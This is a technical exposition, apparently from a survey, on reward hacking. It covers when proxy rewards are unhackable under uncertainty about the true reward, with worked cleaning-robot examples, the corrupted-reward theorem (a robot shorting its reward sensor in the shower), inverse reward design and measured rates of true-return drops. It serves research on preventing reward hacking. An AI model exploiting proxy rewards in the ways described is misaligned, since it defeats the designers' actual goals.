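| Policy | Return under A | Return under B |
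|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen, with probability 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Clean only the attic, with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean only the attic, with probability 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Clean only the bedroom, with probability 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Switching from the first policy to any of the others raises the return under A and lowers it under B, so the proxy must give all four policies the same return. The two attic policies can have equal returns only if the proxy assigns the attic a value of zero. The remaining ties then force the values of the kitchen and the bedroom to zero. The proxy cannot reward the attic or the bedroom, even though A and B agree on their values, because each can be traded against the kitchen.

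The four policies form a finite set, so restricting the robot to finitely many policies does not by itself make the universal definition achievable.

### Finite sets of policies

On a finite set, we can write the universal definition as a condition on the proxy for each pair of policies. Let d be the step from one policy to the other.

| Effect of the step on returns under the admissible rewards | Requirement on the proxy |
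|---|---|
| Some rise and some fall | P·d = 0 |
| Some rise and none fall | P·d ≥ 0 |
| Some fall and none rise | P·d ≤ 0 |
| None change | None |

The proxy must tie every disputed pair, meaning two policies that some admissible rewards rank in opposite orders. On other pairs, it must not contradict the ranking that the admissible rewards share, although it may turn a strict ranking into a tie. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, and they are linear in the proxy's values. Linear programming can therefore check, for each pair of policies, whether the conditions allow the proxy to value one policy 1 higher than the other (P·d = 1). Some non-trivial proxy satisfies the conditions if and only if this is possible for at least one pair.

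When the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the room count [1,1,1] is unhackable against both [1,1.5,2] and [1,1.2,1.5]. This is a mild test, because these two rewards rank the eight policies identically. They rank policies differently only when the robot can act at random. For example, cutting the probability of cleaning the kitchen by 0.5 and raising the probability of cleaning the attic by 0.9 lowers the return under the first reward by 0.1 and raises it under the second by 0.15.

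The room count also passes for much more varied admissible sets. If all rooms have non-negative value, a step that raises the count can lower the true return only if it replaces one clean room with the other two and the first room is worth more than those two together. The room count therefore passes for the infinite set of all rewards under which no room is worth more than the other two combined, so it can be a safe proxy even if the designer has no idea which room matters most.

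For example, suppose the admissible rewards are [1,1.5,2] and [2,1.5,1]. They disagree about 6 of the 28 pairs of policies: the three pairs of single rooms and the three pairs of two-room combinations. A proxy that is unhackable against both rewards must tie all six pairs, so it must give every room the same value. That value can't be negative, because that would reverse the rankings the two rewards share. The only non-trivial proxies that are unhackable against both are therefore positive multiples of the room count. Each admissible reward is hackable against the other, so the designer has to choose a proxy that she knows is not the true reward.

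If the admissible rewards differ slightly more, the only proxy left is one that gives every room a value of zero. Suppose the rewards are [1,1.5,3] and [2,1.5,1]. They too rank every pair of single rooms in opposite orders, so the proxy must give the three rooms the same value. They also rank the kitchen against the attic and bedroom together in opposite orders, so the proxy must tie this pair as well. One room must then be worth the same as two, so each room's value must be zero.

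Theorem 2, which concerns unhackable partners for a single reward, does not extend to sets of rewards, because two admissible rewards may have no non-trivial proxy that is unhackable against both. For example, suppose the admissible rewards are R, which ranks all policies without ties, and its negative −R. They order every pair of policies oppositely, so a proxy that is unhackable against both must tie every pair, which makes it trivial.

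The choice of proxy depends on how many independent directions the disputed steps cover. If they span k of the m dimensions in which the visit counts of the chosen policies vary, the proxy has at most m−k dimensions left, and the rankings on which all admissible rewards agree may restrict it further. In the two-state environment described earlier, m is 2. Suppose the first three rewards are known to be 0, 3 and 2, and the fourth is either 1.2 or 0.9. The two admissible rewards disagree only about how to rank "always action 0" and "stay put". Setting the fourth reward to 1 ties these two policies and keeps all the other rankings, so the resulting proxy is unhackable against both rewards. Every other non-trivial proxy that is unhackable against both is equivalent to it on the four policies. No two of the six steps between the policies are parallel, so a second disputed pair would leave only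 trivial proxies.

### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

An older impossibility result also considers every true reward that could have produced what a system observes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies systems that see a possibly corrupted version of the true reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Skalse and colleagues call this model's observed and true rewards exactly analogous to a proxy and a true reward.

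In the model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward, possibly in a different way in each state. The system is given a class of environments that contains the real one, but not told which one is real. Its policy can depend on everything it has observed so far. Its regret after t steps is the expected total true reward of the best policy for the real environment, minus that of its own policy. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all environments in the class.

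The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. It also assumes the class contains every such reward function and every corruption function. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, for any starting state and number of steps.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward R(s) becomes 1−R(s) and a different corruption function keeps the observed reward the same. The system receives the same observations in both environments, so it behaves identically. If it collects an expected total of G in the original, it collects t−G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can achieve in the original. The highest expected total in the mirror image is t−m, so the system's two regrets are M−G and G−m.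 These add up to M−m, so at least one is (M−m)/2 or more. Choosing the original environment with the largest M−m gives the theorem.

Suppose that at every step the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. Either activity could be worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing the shower risks a regret of t. Choosing each activity half the time limits the worst-case regret to t/2, which equals the bound. The robot can do no better, because the sensor reading fits both possibilities.

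The mirror image reverses every ranking, just as −R does. Under the theorem's assumptions, every pair of policies that some reward ranks strictly is therefore disputed, and only trivial proxies pass the universal definition, even on finite sets of policies. But the two impossibility results require different amounts of uncertainty. The proof by Everitt and colleagues relies on true rewards that are complete opposites. They call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. On a broad class, the universal definition already fails when T contains two almost identical rewards.

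Regret also measures something different from hackability. If the cleaning robot can clean everything and all three rooms have positive value, it can achieve zero regret by cleaning the whole house, without knowing the rooms' values. Yet every non-trivial proxy fails the universal definition if the robot can act at random and the relative values are uncertain. A proxy can also pass and still lead to regret. If the robot can clean at most one room and the true reward is [1,1.5,2], the room count passes, but a robot that maximises it might clean the attic, which is worth half as much as the kitchen.

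Everitt and colleagues next narrow the class of environments, which affects the two standards differently. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the system can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Under these assumptions alone, ordinary methods can still do badly. For any q above 1, in some classes a system that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret per step of 1−1/N, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. A Bayesian system that maximises its expected true reward can do equally badly, because it may have no evidence about which states are corrupt.

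A system that chooses at random among the states with high observed reward does better. If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt and the threshold for "high" is suitable, its long-run regret per step is at most 1−(1−√(q/|S|))². This is about 0.06 when no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt. The guarantee does not require finding out which states are corrupt, so many non-equivalent rewards may remain admissible. On a broad class, the universal definition would therefore still reject every non-trivial proxy.

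To satisfy the universal definition on a broad class, the system would have to identify the true reward, at least up to equivalence. Everitt and colleagues show that it can do so if it can observe each state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable. It is enough for each state's reward to be observable either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupted, since most of those observations must then be correct. The system then learns the true reward in finite expected time, and using that reward as the proxy satisfies the definition.

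### Harmless disagreements

The main objection to the universal definition is that it rejects proxies for disagreements that would do no harm. It ignores how large a loss is, how likely training is to cause it and how plausible it is that the affected reward is the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges the first two problems for its own pairwise definition, saying that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. A set of rewards makes the problem worse, because the reversal may occur under a reward that is not the true one. Other standards are more lenient, such as requiring only that the optimised policy do no worse than a reference policy, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes as less strict than the pairwise definition.

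The case in which the kitchen is worth 2 or 2.01 illustrates the objection. If the designer uses the lower value in the proxy, the proxy is hackable against the higher one. But a step can reduce the amount of kitchen cleaning by at most 1, so no step that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by as much as 0.01. A designer would have little reason to reject this proxy.

The reply is the one Skalse and colleagues give for the pairwise definition, that it assumes nothing about how the optimiser searches because training is unpredictable. In one of their examples, better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait in a simulated running robot, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

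The defence also applies to the universal definition. If a proxy passes, the true return never falls along any sequence of policies with rising proxy return, whichever admissible reward is true. The designer can stop training at any point without having lost true return, and she doesn't need to know which policies come next.

This is a good reason to consider every step, but not to reject a proxy over every loss, however small. A tolerance for small losses also assumes nothing about the search. Suppose every admissible reward R differs from the proxy by at most η for each action in each state. For a step d that the proxy approves,

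R·d = P·d + (R−P)·d.

The first term on the right is positive. The visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1−γ), so the second term is at least −2η/(1−γ). No approved step can therefore lower the return of any admissible reward by more than 2η/(1−γ), which is 20η when γ is 0.9 and 200η when γ is 0.99. The same bound applies to a whole sequence of approved steps, because if every step raises the proxy return, the single step from the first policy to the last raises it too.

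With this tolerance, a non-trivial proxy can pass on a broad class even if the admissible rewards are not equivalent. The result depends on units, so the designer first has to put the rewards on a common scale. The bound is also useful only if her uncertainty is small everywhere. In the example of the robot that meets lava, her tests are consistent with any penalty for lava, however large, so no finite η covers all the admissible rewards.

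## Unhackable against at least one admissible true reward

On a broad class of policies, a non-trivial proxy P passes the existential definition exactly when the admissible set T contains a trivial reward or a reward equivalent to P. If P passes, some reward R in T is unhackable against it, and Theorem 1 implies that R is trivial or equivalent to P. Conversely, P is unhackable against any trivial or equivalent reward.

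Under this definition, the designer only has to check whether T contains at least one reward that meets the condition, whereas the universal definition requires every member of T to meet it.

### Checking membership

Reducing two rewards to a standard form makes it easier to check whether they are equivalent. *STARC* (2023) describes linear functions that do this. They change a reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and give two rewards the same standard form exactly when the rewards differ only by these operations.

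In the two-state environment, we can choose the shaping so that action 0 earns nothing in either state. If the four rewards are a, b, c and d, in the same order as before, they become 0, u, 0 and v, where

u = b − 1.5a + 0.5c and v = d − 0.5a − 0.5c.

The rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1.2 give u = 4 and v = 0.2, while 0, 2, 0 and 0.1 give u = 2 and v = 0.1. Both u and v are twice as large for the first reward function as for the second, so the two reward functions are equivalent.

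A reward is trivial when u and v are both zero. It does not have to be constant. For example, the rewards 0, 1, −2 and −1 give every policy a return of −1. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), adding a reward term never changes the ranking of policies if and only if all actions in each reachable state have the same value under that term, counting the best possible future rewards. These are the trivial terms to look for in T.

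If T is the set of rewards that satisfy some non-strict linear inequalities, a single linear program can check whether the proxy P passes. It searches for a number λ ≥ 0 and a potential Φ such that λP, shaped with Φ, satisfies all the inequalities. The shaped reward is equivalent to P if λ > 0 and trivial if λ = 0. P passes if a solution exists and fails otherwise.

### When every proxy passes

If T contains a constant reward, every proxy passes, including the negative of the true reward. A designer can easily include a constant reward by accident, for example by requiring only that preferred sequences of events have at least as high a return as the alternatives, or only that an expert's policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both requirements, since it gives all sequences the same return and makes all policies optimal. Requiring a strictly higher return for at least one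 preferred policy excludes all trivial rewards.

Every proxy also passes if T contains all rewards. Limiting rewards to values between 0 and 1 does not change this, because we can scale and shift any reward to fit this range without changing how it ranks policies. For every proxy to pass, it is enough for T to contain one reward for each possible ranking.

The definition is also empty if the designer builds T around the proxy. If T contains every reward within some distance of P, it contains P itself, so P passes however bad it is.

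Some sets built around the proxy exclude the proxy but still contain an equivalent reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. In the two-state environment, a policy that picks each action half the time takes every action in every state equally often. With these frequencies as weights, the correlation between the equivalent rewards 0, 3, 2, 1.2 and 0, 4, 0, 0.2 is only about 0.76.

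More generally, suppose there are at least two states and the policy used to measure correlation takes every action in every state. We can choose a non-constant shaping term F whose correlation with P is zero or negative, reversing its sign if necessary. Adding a multiple of F to P doesn't change the ranking of policies. As the multiple grows, the sum's correlation with P falls continuously from 1 towards F's correlation with P, so it takes every value between 0 and 1. For any such correlation, the set therefore contains a reward equivalent to P.

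On a finite set of policies, a few non-trivial admissible rewards can be enough for every proxy to pass. For the four deterministic policies in the two-state environment, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings. If we plot u against v, the directions that produce these rankings form 12 arcs of a circle, and one pair of policies ties at each boundary. A reward at a boundary is unhackable against all rewards on the two adjacent arcs and at the next boundary on either side. Every proxy therefore passes if there are six admissible rewards, one at every other boundary.

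### Proxies between the admissible rewards

Suppose T contains no trivial reward and the class of policies is broad. The pairwise theorem applies to each reward in T separately, so a non-trivial proxy passes only if it ranks policies exactly as one of those rewards does. If T consists of five rewards, no two equivalent, the non-trivial proxies that pass produce exactly five rankings.

A weighted average of two non-equivalent members of T usually ranks policies differently from both. Let r₁ and r₂ be their projections, as before, and let w be between 0 and 1. If wr₁ + (1−w)r₂ were a positive multiple of r₁, then r₂ would also be a multiple of r₁, and a negative one because the rewards are not equivalent. The same argument applies with r₁ and r₂ exchanged. So unless the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, their average is hackable against both. It is then unhackable against some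 member of T only if T contains another reward equivalent to it.

This can exclude the proxy that limits losses best. Suppose again that the cleaning robot can clean each room with any probability and that the kitchen is worth either 2 or 3. The table shows the loss of true return that a single approved step can approach but not exceed, whichever value is true.

| Kitchen value in the proxy | Existential definition | Loss if the true value is 2 | Loss if the true value is 3 |
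|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | passes | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | passes | 0.83 | 0 |

For example, if the proxy values the kitchen at 2, the robot can stop cleaning it and instead clean the bedroom, plus the attic slightly more than half the time. This raises the proxy return slightly but lowers the true return by almost 1 if the kitchen is worth 3. This proxy, which has the middle value, fails even though its largest possible loss is the smallest of the three.

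### Rejecting a proxy without knowing the true reward

The definition is more useful when a proxy fails it. The proxy is then hackable against every admissible reward, so the designer knows that some step would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, even without knowing which reward is true. Narrowing T can't change that, so the proxy can pass later only if she adds a reward to T that she had ruled out.

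However, the harmful step may depend on which reward is true, as it does for the proxy [1,1.5,2.5]. The designer then knows that some step is harmful but not which one, so she can't make the proxy safe just by forbidding a step she knows is harmful. She would know of such a step only if the proxy failed the common-harm definition.

Whether the failure matters in practice depends on how much harm these steps can do. Let p and r be the projections of the proxy and an admissible reward, and let θ be the angle between them. The direction used to prove Theorem 1, p/|p| − r/|r|, has length 2 sin(θ/2), and its inner product with r/|r| is −2 sin²(θ/2). A step of length ρ in this direction therefore lowers the true return by

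|r| ρ sin(θ/2).

If every admissible reward is at least some fixed angle from the proxy, the formula gives a positive minimum for the harm that a step of length ρ can do, whichever reward is true. For example, the room count [1,1,1] is about 15 degrees from [1,1.5,2] and 25 degrees from [1,1.5,3], while [1,1.5,2.5] is only about 6 and 5 degrees from the same two rewards. Both proxies fail, but the designer has more reason to reject the room count. If T contains rewards at arbitrarily small angles from the proxy, the formula gives no positive minimum.

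### Pareto optimality in large classes of environments

A similar problem arises in general reinforcement learning, where the environment is unknown and may respond to everything that has happened so far. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a return in all of them and a higher return in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy is Pareto optimal if it maximises the average return under a prior that gives every environment positive weight. He regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal system.

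Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this condition excludes no policy if the class contains every computable environment. Suppose a policy σ had at least as high a return as π in every environment and a higher return in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that is possible under both. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of this history. If the next action is the one π chooses, every later reward is 1. Otherwise, every later reward is 0.

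Both policies receive the same rewards until they diverge, after which π earns the maximum and σ earns nothing. If they first differ at the third action and γ is 0.5, the return of π is higher by 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. This contradicts the assumption that σ is at least as good everywhere.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". These environments are computable even if π is not, because a program for one needs to store only a finite history and one action. They also have finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial in much smaller classes too. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the proof to stochastic policies by choosing an action that π takes with higher probability than σ does. The advantage of π is then proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

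If two policies have different visit counts f and g, the reward f−g gives the first policy a higher return than the second, because the difference between their returns is (f−g)·(f−g), which is positive. So if T contains all rewards, no policy has a higher return than another under every admissible reward. Likewise, every proxy then passes the existential definition.

However, the buddy environment can vary with the rival policy, whereas the existential definition requires the same reward for every step. In this respect, Pareto optimality is closer to the common-harm definition. For a different result, Leike and Hutter construct a single environment that penalises every departure from π by giving a reward of 0 forever after the first action that π would not choose. That construction requires π to be computable.

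Pareto optimality excludes nothing in the class of all computable environments, but the existential definition can exclude most proxies, because a designer's admissible set can be much smaller than the set of all rewards.

### Proxies that fit the evidence

A designer who can't identify the true reward can still choose a proxy consistent with the evidence. This is a possible defence of the existential definition, but it works only if she ignores trivial rewards. If T contains every reward that fits the evidence and none of them is trivial, then on a broad class a non-trivial proxy passes exactly when it is equivalent to one of them. But if T contains a trivial reward, a proxy can pass even though it contradicts every comparison the designer has made.

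Consistency is a good standard when the evidence leaves little uncertainty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) considers learning a reward from a person's behaviour. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on the actions' values. If this model is correct, the person's exact policy determines how the true reward ranks all policies. Every reward in T then gives the same ranking, so the existential and universal definitions agree for non-trivial rewards.

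Less precise evidence may also be enough to limit the harm from hacking. Suppose any two rewards in T differ by at most η for each action in each state. If the designer uses one of them as the proxy, it may be hackable, but she knows from the bound derived earlier that no approved step lowers the true return by more than 2η/(1−γ).

Neither argument helps when the admissible rewards differ greatly. In the lava example, a reward with no penalty for lava and one with a large penalty both qualify as proxies, but the first gives the robot no reason to avoid lava. The designer's tests did not provide the information needed to choose between them.

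## Averaging over a prior on true rewards

A designer who can't rule out any admissible reward may still find some more plausible than others. If she gives each reward R in T a probability w(R), she can average any of three things. Averaging the returns gives the mean-reward definition, and averaging the yes-or-no verdicts on hackability gives the probabilistic definition. She can also average the losses that hacking could cause. The best proxy often depends on which of these she averages.

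### Inferring the probabilities from the designer's proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain the probabilities by treating the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the reward she wants, an inference problem they call inverse reward design. They assume she is more likely to write a proxy if optimising it in the environment she had in mind produces behaviour with a high true return.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares that a robot crosses. Let φ be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises the proxy in the training environment. If R now stands for the true weights, the true return of this robot is R·φ, and the designer writes the proxy with a probability proportional to exp(βR·φ). The number β measures how reliably she picks good proxies. Bayes' rule then gives

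Pr(R | proxy) ∝ w(R) exp(βR·φ) / Z(R),

where Z(R) is the sum of exp(βR·φ′) over the feature counts φ′ that each proxy she could have written would produce.

Suppose the training map offers a shortcut across grass and a detour along a dirt track. The shortcut saves time worth 1 but incurs the true penalty for grass, which is 3 or 0.5 with equal prior probability. The designer can write one of two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that leads to the detour. If β is 2, she does this with probability 0.98 when the penalty is 3 and 0.27 when it is 0.5, so the probability of the larger penalty rises from 50% to 79%. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava penalty does not affect the true return of either proxy, and the probabilities of different lava penalties do not change.

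Computing Z(R) is the hard part, because each proxy in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling a few proxies. Alternatively, they treat the designer's proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and infer the reward from those. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the method, assumes only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior.

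The result is only as good as the prior and the model of the designer's mistakes. If the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward, the true reward can't be inferred from any proxy. This could happen if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain, since a weighted sum of colours is unlikely to capture what the designer cares about. The model also treats her errors as random, whereas a real designer might make the same mistake every time.

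### The mean reward

A policy's expected true return is its return under the mean reward M. Since M is a single reward function, Theorem 1 applies unchanged. If M and the proxy are both non-trivial, then on a broad class the proxy passes the mean-reward definition exactly when it is equivalent to M. Fully optimising such a proxy gives the highest expected true return that any policy can achieve, which is the best possible result for a designer who trusts her probabilities and cares only about expected return.

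If M is trivial, every proxy passes. M is trivial under any symmetric prior, which gives each reward R the same probability as −R, and under any prior with the same mean for every action in every state, because M is then constant. No step changes the expected true return in these cases, but a step can still change the actual return a lot. Suppose the true reward is [1,1.5,2] or its negative, with equal probability. A cleaning robot that switches from cleaning nothing to cleaning the whole house then gains or loses 4.5, and the definition allows any proxy that rewards the switch.

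The same cancellation can hide the danger of lava. If the prior makes bonuses and penalties for lava equally likely, the mean lava weight is zero, and tests on grass and dirt don't change it. A robot that plans with the mean reward then has no reason to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore reject this method, which ignores the uncertainty they worked to infer. Their robot instead samples some rewards from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest return under the worst of them. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava, so the robot goes round it.

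They tested this on maps with about 5% lava, after the designer had written her proxy for a map with none. A robot that optimised the proxy literally entered lava more often than the risk-averse robot. Both did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The risk-averse robot did worse because, from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, it had to infer rewards that were linear in the raw observations, and the labels are not a linear function of those observations. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, which requires a single sampled reward to capture the worst case for every type of terrain at once. A small sample may not contain such a reward.

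Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all returns under one reward doesn't change the best policy under the mean, but it can change which reward is worst. Suppose a robot has two routes, and we shift each reward so that the second route has a return of zero. The robot then takes the first route only if it is better under every sampled reward. If we set the first route to zero instead, the robot takes the second only if that one is better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The most successful was the average feature counts from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what the proxy produced in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to compute a risk-averse policy, and says the aim is to choose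 actions whose possible rewards have low variance.

Other researchers use a similar posterior but still average over it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot combines the proxies into one posterior and maximises expected reward. Averaging is more reasonable if the training environments together contain everything the robot will meet, because the posterior then depends less on the original prior.

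The disagreement is partly about how far to trust the prior. If a designer really thought lava was as likely to help as to harm, and by the same amount, crossing it would not lower the expected reward. Few people believe this of unfamiliar terrain, and if the prior gave lava a negative enough mean, even a robot that plans with the mean would avoid it. Worst-case planning guards against a prior that leaves out such knowledge, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it also makes their robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem.

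### How the scale of each reward affects the mean

The mean depends on each reward's size as well as how it ranks policies. As shown earlier, the room count [1,1,1] narrowly passes the mean-reward definition on the eight deterministic policies when A = [1,1.5,2] and B = [1,1.5,3] are equally likely.

Doubling B to [2,3,6] doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the mean becomes [1.5,2.25,4]. Under the new mean, cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 4, and cleaning the attic and bedroom has a return of 3.75. The room count ranks these two policies in the opposite order, so it is hackable against the new mean. Doubling B has the same effect on the mean's ranking as raising B's probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

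To use the mean, the designer has to decide how much a unit of return under one reward is worth under another. The universal, existential, probabilistic and common-harm definitions don't require this, since they depend only on how each admissible reward ranks policies. One convention, which Karwowski and colleagues use when they measure losses, is to rescale each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. Under the mean of the rescaled A and B, the kitchen has a return of 0.495 and the attic and bedroom together have 0.505, so the room count passes. But this convention assumes that the difference between the best and worst policies matters equally under every admissible reward, which is doubtful if lava would destroy the robot under one reward and only slow it down under another.

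Inverse reward design gives the scale of a reward a meaning, because R and β enter the formula only as a product. Doubling a reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and describes a designer who makes fewer mistakes. The designer's proxy reward then provides some evidence about scale, but only for features that vary in training, so it can't show how large the lava penalty is compared with the grass penalty.

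### The probability of a hackable pair

On a broad class, a non-trivial proxy P is unhackable only against trivial rewards and rewards equivalent to P. The prior probability that P and the true reward form a hackable pair is therefore

1 − Pr(R is trivial) − Pr(R is equivalent to P).

Suppose the prior has a density, so any set of rewards with zero volume has probability zero. If R is trivial or equivalent to P, its projection r is zero or a positive multiple of p. These projections form a half-line in n dimensions, which has zero volume if n is at least 2. Both probabilities in the formula are then zero, so every non-trivial proxy is hackable with probability 1. The probabilistic definition therefore fails for every q below 1, even if the prior is tightly concentrated around the proxy.

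The exception is n = 1, as in an environment with one state and two actions. The half-line then makes up half of all possible projections, so a proxy can easily rank policies correctly by chance.

The argument works even if the prior has no density, as long as no single ranking has positive probability and the true reward is almost never trivial. For example, suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5, and the kitchen a uniformly random amount from 2 to 2.01. These rewards lie on a short line segment, so the prior has no density in three dimensions. But any proxy is equivalent to at most one of them, so it is still hackable with probability 1 when the robot can act at random.

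If the prior gives positive probability to individual non-trivial rewards, the best non-trivial proxy matches the most probable ranking. Suppose A has probability 0.4, while B and 2B have probability 0.3 each. Doubling a reward doesn't change its ranking, so the ranking shared by B and 2B has a total probability of 0.6. A designer who wants to minimise the probability of a hackable pair should therefore use B.

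But the most probable ranking can be a very bad choice. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the true reward is −A, which penalises all cleaning, and that otherwise the kitchen's value again lies between 2 and 2.01. The proxy −A is then hackable with probability 0.98, and every other non-trivial proxy is hackable with probability 1. The criterion therefore favours −A, which is almost certainly the reverse of what the designer wants. This happens because the criterion counts a nearly right proxy as hackable, just as it does a badly wrong one.

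On a finite set of policies, the probability that a proxy is hackable is more informative, because a range of similar rewards can rank the policies the same way. If the robot has only its eight deterministic policies and the kitchen's value is uniform between 2 and 3, the room count is hackable exactly when that value is above 2.5, so the probability is 1/2. The probability is zero for the proxy [1,1.5,2.5], because it ties the only two policies whose order depends on the kitchen's value.

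### The expected size of the loss

We can distinguish a slightly wrong proxy from a badly wrong one by calculating how much true return an approved step can lose. We measure a step's length as the Euclidean distance between the visit counts of its two policies, and consider all steps of length at most 1. A broad class may contain only shorter steps, but the loss in any direction is proportional to the length, so a smaller maximum length only rescales the result.

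Let θ be the angle between the projections p and r, and suppose first that θ is at most 90 degrees. Split r into a part along p, of length |r| cos θ, and a part perpendicular to p, of length |r| sin θ. An approved step has a positive component along p, so the first part of r never lowers the true return. The second part lowers the true return most, by |r| sin θ, when the step points directly against that part. Such a step leaves the proxy return unchanged, so it is not approved. But a small enough tilt towards p raises the proxy return while keeping the loss as close to |r| sin θ as we like.

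If θ is more than 90 degrees, a step pointing directly against r raises the proxy return. It lowers the true return by |r|, the most that any step of length 1 can lose. The limit on the loss is therefore

L(P,R) = |r| sin θ if θ ≤ 90°, and |r| if θ > 90°.

For small angles, this is about twice |r| sin(θ/2), the loss in the direction used to prove Theorem 1. The sine also appears in a theorem of Karwowski and colleagues. By that theorem, for angles up to 90 degrees, a step lowers the return under some reward within an angle θ of the proxy if and only if it raises the proxy return by less than |p| sin θ per unit of length.

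The designer can average L over the prior. The next table shows this average for a cleaning robot that can clean each room with any probability, when A and B are equally likely. The length of a step here is the distance between two lists of cleaning probabilities.

| Proxy | Mean-reward definition | Probability of a hackable pair | Loss limit under A | Loss limit under B | Expected loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
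| −A | fails | 1 | 2.69 | 3.50 | 3.10 |
| [1,1,1] | fails | 1 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| A | fails | 1/2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| [1,1.5,2.5] | holds | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| B | fails | 1/2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |

The first two proxies fail the mean-reward definition and are certain to be hackable, but the room count's expected loss limit is only about a third of −A's. A and B also have the same verdicts in the second and third columns, but B has slightly lower losses.

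B even does better as a proxy than the mean reward [1,1.5,2.5], although optimising the mean gives the highest expected return. Under the mean-reward definition, we average the rewards before searching for a bad step, whereas here we find the worst step for each reward separately and then average the losses. When the mean reward is the proxy, a step that is bad under A is good under B, so the expected return never falls, but each reward still has its own bad step.

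The expected loss limit depends on scale too. B is the best of the five proxies because it is the longer of the two vectors, so an error causes a larger loss when B is the true reward. If we doubled A, A would become the best proxy.

This measure also behaves sensibly when the designer knows nothing. Suppose r has a fixed length and is equally likely to point in any direction. The mean reward is then trivial, so every proxy passes the mean-reward definition. The expected loss limit is the same for every non-trivial proxy, but it is large. It is about 82% of |r| when n is 2 and approaches |r| as n grows, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

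To bound the loss for steps of any length, we can multiply L by the length of the longest possible step, which Karwowski and colleagues point out is at most 2/(1−γ). If γ is 0.9, no approved step can lose more than 20 times L. Like the tolerance discussed earlier, this bound holds for any path of training, so it probably overstates the harm in any particular case.

### How often training lowers the true return

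Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising an imperfect proxy lowers the true return in practice. They used four kinds of environment:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, in which the system can move or wait and two opposite corners end the episode
- grids with sides of 2 to 9 squares and a cliff along the bottom, where any move next to the edge has a 50% chance of ending in a fall
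- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transition probabilities
- branching trees 2 to 9 levels deep, where half of the end points stop the episode and the others lead back to the root.

The researchers varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward, using ten blends for each pair, after setting between 10% and 90% of the values in both rewards to zero. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, using two training methods. This produced 30,400 data points. They recorded a drop whenever the true return under full optimisation was below its highest value at lower pressure, however small the difference.

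The true return dropped in only 19.3% of cases, even though almost every proxy was hackable. Drops are rarer because training follows one path, whereas a proxy and true reward count as a hackable pair if any possible policy change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

The geometry of visit counts explains why many paths avoid the bad steps. Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. While every visit count is positive, this direction is p, and moving along it raises the true return if the angle between p and r is below 90 degrees. When a visit count reaches zero, the path hits the boundary of the polytope and must turn along it. The true return can then start to fall, but only if the angle between p and r is larger than the angle between p and a line perpendicular to the boundary. A proxy close to the true reward is therefore less likely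 to cause a drop. The risk of a drop increases as optimisation continues, because the path turns further from p at each new boundary. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training early.

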